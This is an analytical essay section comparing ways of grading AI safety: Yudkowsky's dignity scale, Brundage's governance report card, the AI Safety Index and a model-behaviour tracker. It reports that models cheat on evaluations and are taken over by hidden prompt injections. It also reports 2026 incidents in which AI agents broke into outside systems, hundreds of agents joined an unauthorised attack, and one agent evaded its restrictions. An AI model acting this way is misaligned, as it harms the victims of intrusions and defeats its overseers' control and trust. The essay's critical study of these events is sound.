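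He measured dignity on a logarithmic scale, adding one unit each time the odds of survival double, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95% therefore adds the same amount of dignity.

Unlike a fixed limit, this counterfactual standard gives credit for every improvement, however far away success is. Yudkowsky also hoped it would discourage people from basing their plans on convenient assumptions to keep their hopes up. But nobody can measure humanity's odds of survival, so people can only argue about whether a project raised them.

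Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, replied in 2023 with a post called "Success without dignity". He thought that even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, humanity would have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover, with some luck and fairly simple precautions. He stressed that this was no reason to relax, because extra effort matters most when the outcome could go either way.

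Yudkowsky's own scale implies that Karnofsky's more hopeful view gives people a stronger reason to work. If the chance of survival is about 50%, doubling the odds adds 17 percentage points, but if it is 1%, the same achievement adds only one.

The two standards can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same history. Suppose companies carelessly run a 20% risk of catastrophe, and no catastrophe happens. They succeeded if judged by results, but they did badly if judged by dignity and they could easily have cut the risk to 5%. Many of the survivors would prefer the first verdict because of outcome bias.

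### Miles Brundage's grades for AI governance

The best-known report card on AI governance is *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (Brundage, 2023), which grades six areas that Miles Brundage thought humanity would need to get right. Brundage was an insider who worked at OpenAI when he published it, though he spoke only for himself.

| Area | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of AI's benefits and risks | B- | The public saw the risks and policymakers were discussing them |
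| Regulation | C+ | Policymakers had recently begun to take the issue seriously |
| Technical tools for safety and policy | C- | Too few people, and much inefficient investment |
| Public influence over private decisions | D+ | Little effort so far |
| Steering AI towards protective uses | D+ | The market was deciding almost everything |
| Society's resilience | F | Fake videos and scams were spreading, and few people were preparing for job losses |

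The grades, which average about a C-, are forecasts. Brundage imagined that AI would match or exceed human abilities within the decade, assumed that current trends would continue, and asked how people would then judge the preparations. His B- therefore did not mean that the world was nearly ready in 2023.

He mostly used absolute standards, grading the world against what he thought success would require. For public influence, success meant something like everyone having an equal say over AI. He added that authoritarian governments might limit how high that grade could go, so people working on AI may be unable to meet the standard.

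Brundage also said he was partly grading on a curve. He meant that he would probably never give an A in any area, because he wanted people to keep looking for what they had missed, whereas the phrase usually means grading students relative to one another. This protects against complacency but makes it harder to tell good work from excellent work. Brundage also chose the areas and the grades himself, without a rule for turning evidence into a letter, so somebody else could have reached quite different results from the same facts.

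Brundage's later writing adopts a more modest standard. In late 2024, he said the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he acknowledges that the country is well behind on that goal. He now hopes, at best, to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that would have been possible if AI had progressed more slowly and work had started earlier.

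Removing 80% of the risk would be an impressive result given how little time is left. But if the risk would otherwise be 10% over a decade, 2% would remain, or about 0.2% a year. That is 200,000 times Russell's limit, so even the best achievable policy could be far too dangerous to accept.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, most recently in July 2026. That edition uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety policies, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

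Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven experts, including Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
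|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in grade mean very little. OpenAI missed the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02, and one passage of the index lists it as a C+ anyway. Its apparent fall from a C+ in the previous edition may not reflect any real change. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to dismiss this way.

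The institute told its experts to use absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. Anthropic had the highest overall score and led five of the six areas, so a comparator standard would have given it an A. Under the absolute standards, even a company that matched the best performance in every area would score only about a C+ or a B-.

The index grades companies against absolute standards, not all of which are achievable. The experts criticised every company for not running trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do dangerous things. They also found that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Companies could fix both problems with known methods and money. For existential safety, the experts wanted a credible plan for controlling AI that is much more capable than people, and nobody has one. The only way for a company to earn an A in this area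 soon may be to stop building more capable systems.

Averaging the areas also hides how a company does on existential safety, which is what many readers most want to know. A company with an F in that area and an A in the other five would score 3.33, a B+ overall. It could be open, well governed and careful with today's products while having no idea how to control the systems it planned to build next.

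Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. David Krueger, one of the seven experts, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published with the results. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one severe expert lowered the average or all seven agreed.

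Severe graders would lower everyone's grades, so this objection casts more doubt on the C+ than on the order of the companies. The choice of indicators could affect the order as well as the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but they measure agreement and cooperation with the grader more than safety.

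Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is true, but customers can also remove controls or never add any. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, in which open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

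Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares how models behave instead of what companies promise. One test measured how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could take control of a model within 15 attempts. The rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. Another test measured how often models cheated to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Google therefore had the best model on one test and a very bad one on the other, which a single grade for the company would hide.

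These are comparator standards, so the top-ranked model may still not be safe enough. If 100 attackers each had an independent 2.3% chance of taking control of that model, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would succeed. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". He also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so other researchers have good reason to repeat the tests.

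### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

The index's evidence stopped a few weeks before a series of incidents that tested all these standards. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, as early as April, during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

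In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most work with its most capable models and, according to the Wall Street Journal, shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By the time Mowshowitz's *AI #195* came out in November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic paused new releases at the end of that month.

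Nobody died in these incidents, so they did not themselves break a limit on the risk of extinction. But if five such break-ins happened every year, the average chance of one leading to extinction would have to be below 1 in 500 million to stay within Russell's limit. Nobody could make a serious case that the chance is that low. Compliance with a simpler fixed limit, that agents under test must never enter anyone else's systems, can be judged immediately, and both companies failed.

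The difficulty of the problem excuses them only a little. Setting up a test wrongly is an ordinary mistake, unrelated to the unsolved parts of alignment. OpenAI has a somewhat better excuse, because agents that are good at breaking into computers are hard to contain, but it chose to run a test with more than a thousand of them. If the field is failing at the easy parts of the problem, the critics who worry about a steam-engine world have a point.

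The incidents are more useful as warnings of what more capable agents could do than as reassurance. The companies could say that the agents might have damaged a hospital or a power grid, and that safety staff did eventually find out what had happened. This is a weak defence of OpenAI's monitoring, since the victim of the July attack noticed it first, and near misses that comfort people also make them less careful. The incidents also weaken Barak's main reason for hope, because if hundreds of agents will cooperate in an unauthorised attack, it is harder to trust one model to report another.

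The two companies that disclosed the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic, also had the two highest scores in the July index. The index may be a poor guide to accidents, but these companies also have some of the most capable agents, test them heavily, and publish more about their failures than most competitors do. A company that has reported no break-ins may be safer, or it may not have looked for them. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many tests each company ran and how closely it watched them, just as calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven.

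Both companies do worst when judged by the achievable standard. Engineers already know how to cut a test system off from the internet, watch it while it runs, and check the setup before it starts. The pauses show that the companies could also stop to make improvements. But pauses of a few weeks at single companies don't disprove Barak's argument that a pause across the whole AI field was not feasible.

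OpenAI and Anthropic did better after their near misses than NASA did with its damaged seals, because they stopped some of their work instead of treating the incidents as normal. Still, OpenAI's August pause did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a stricter standard than the model it replaced. A published list of tests that GPT-6.1 failed and its successor had to pass would have let them check.

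Yudkowsky's standard is whether humanity's odds improved, and for these incidents that depends mostly on what changed afterwards. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI now lets at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House gave frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of the bills would require a licence before release. If Congress passes any of the three, companies will no longer be the only judges of when a pause should end.
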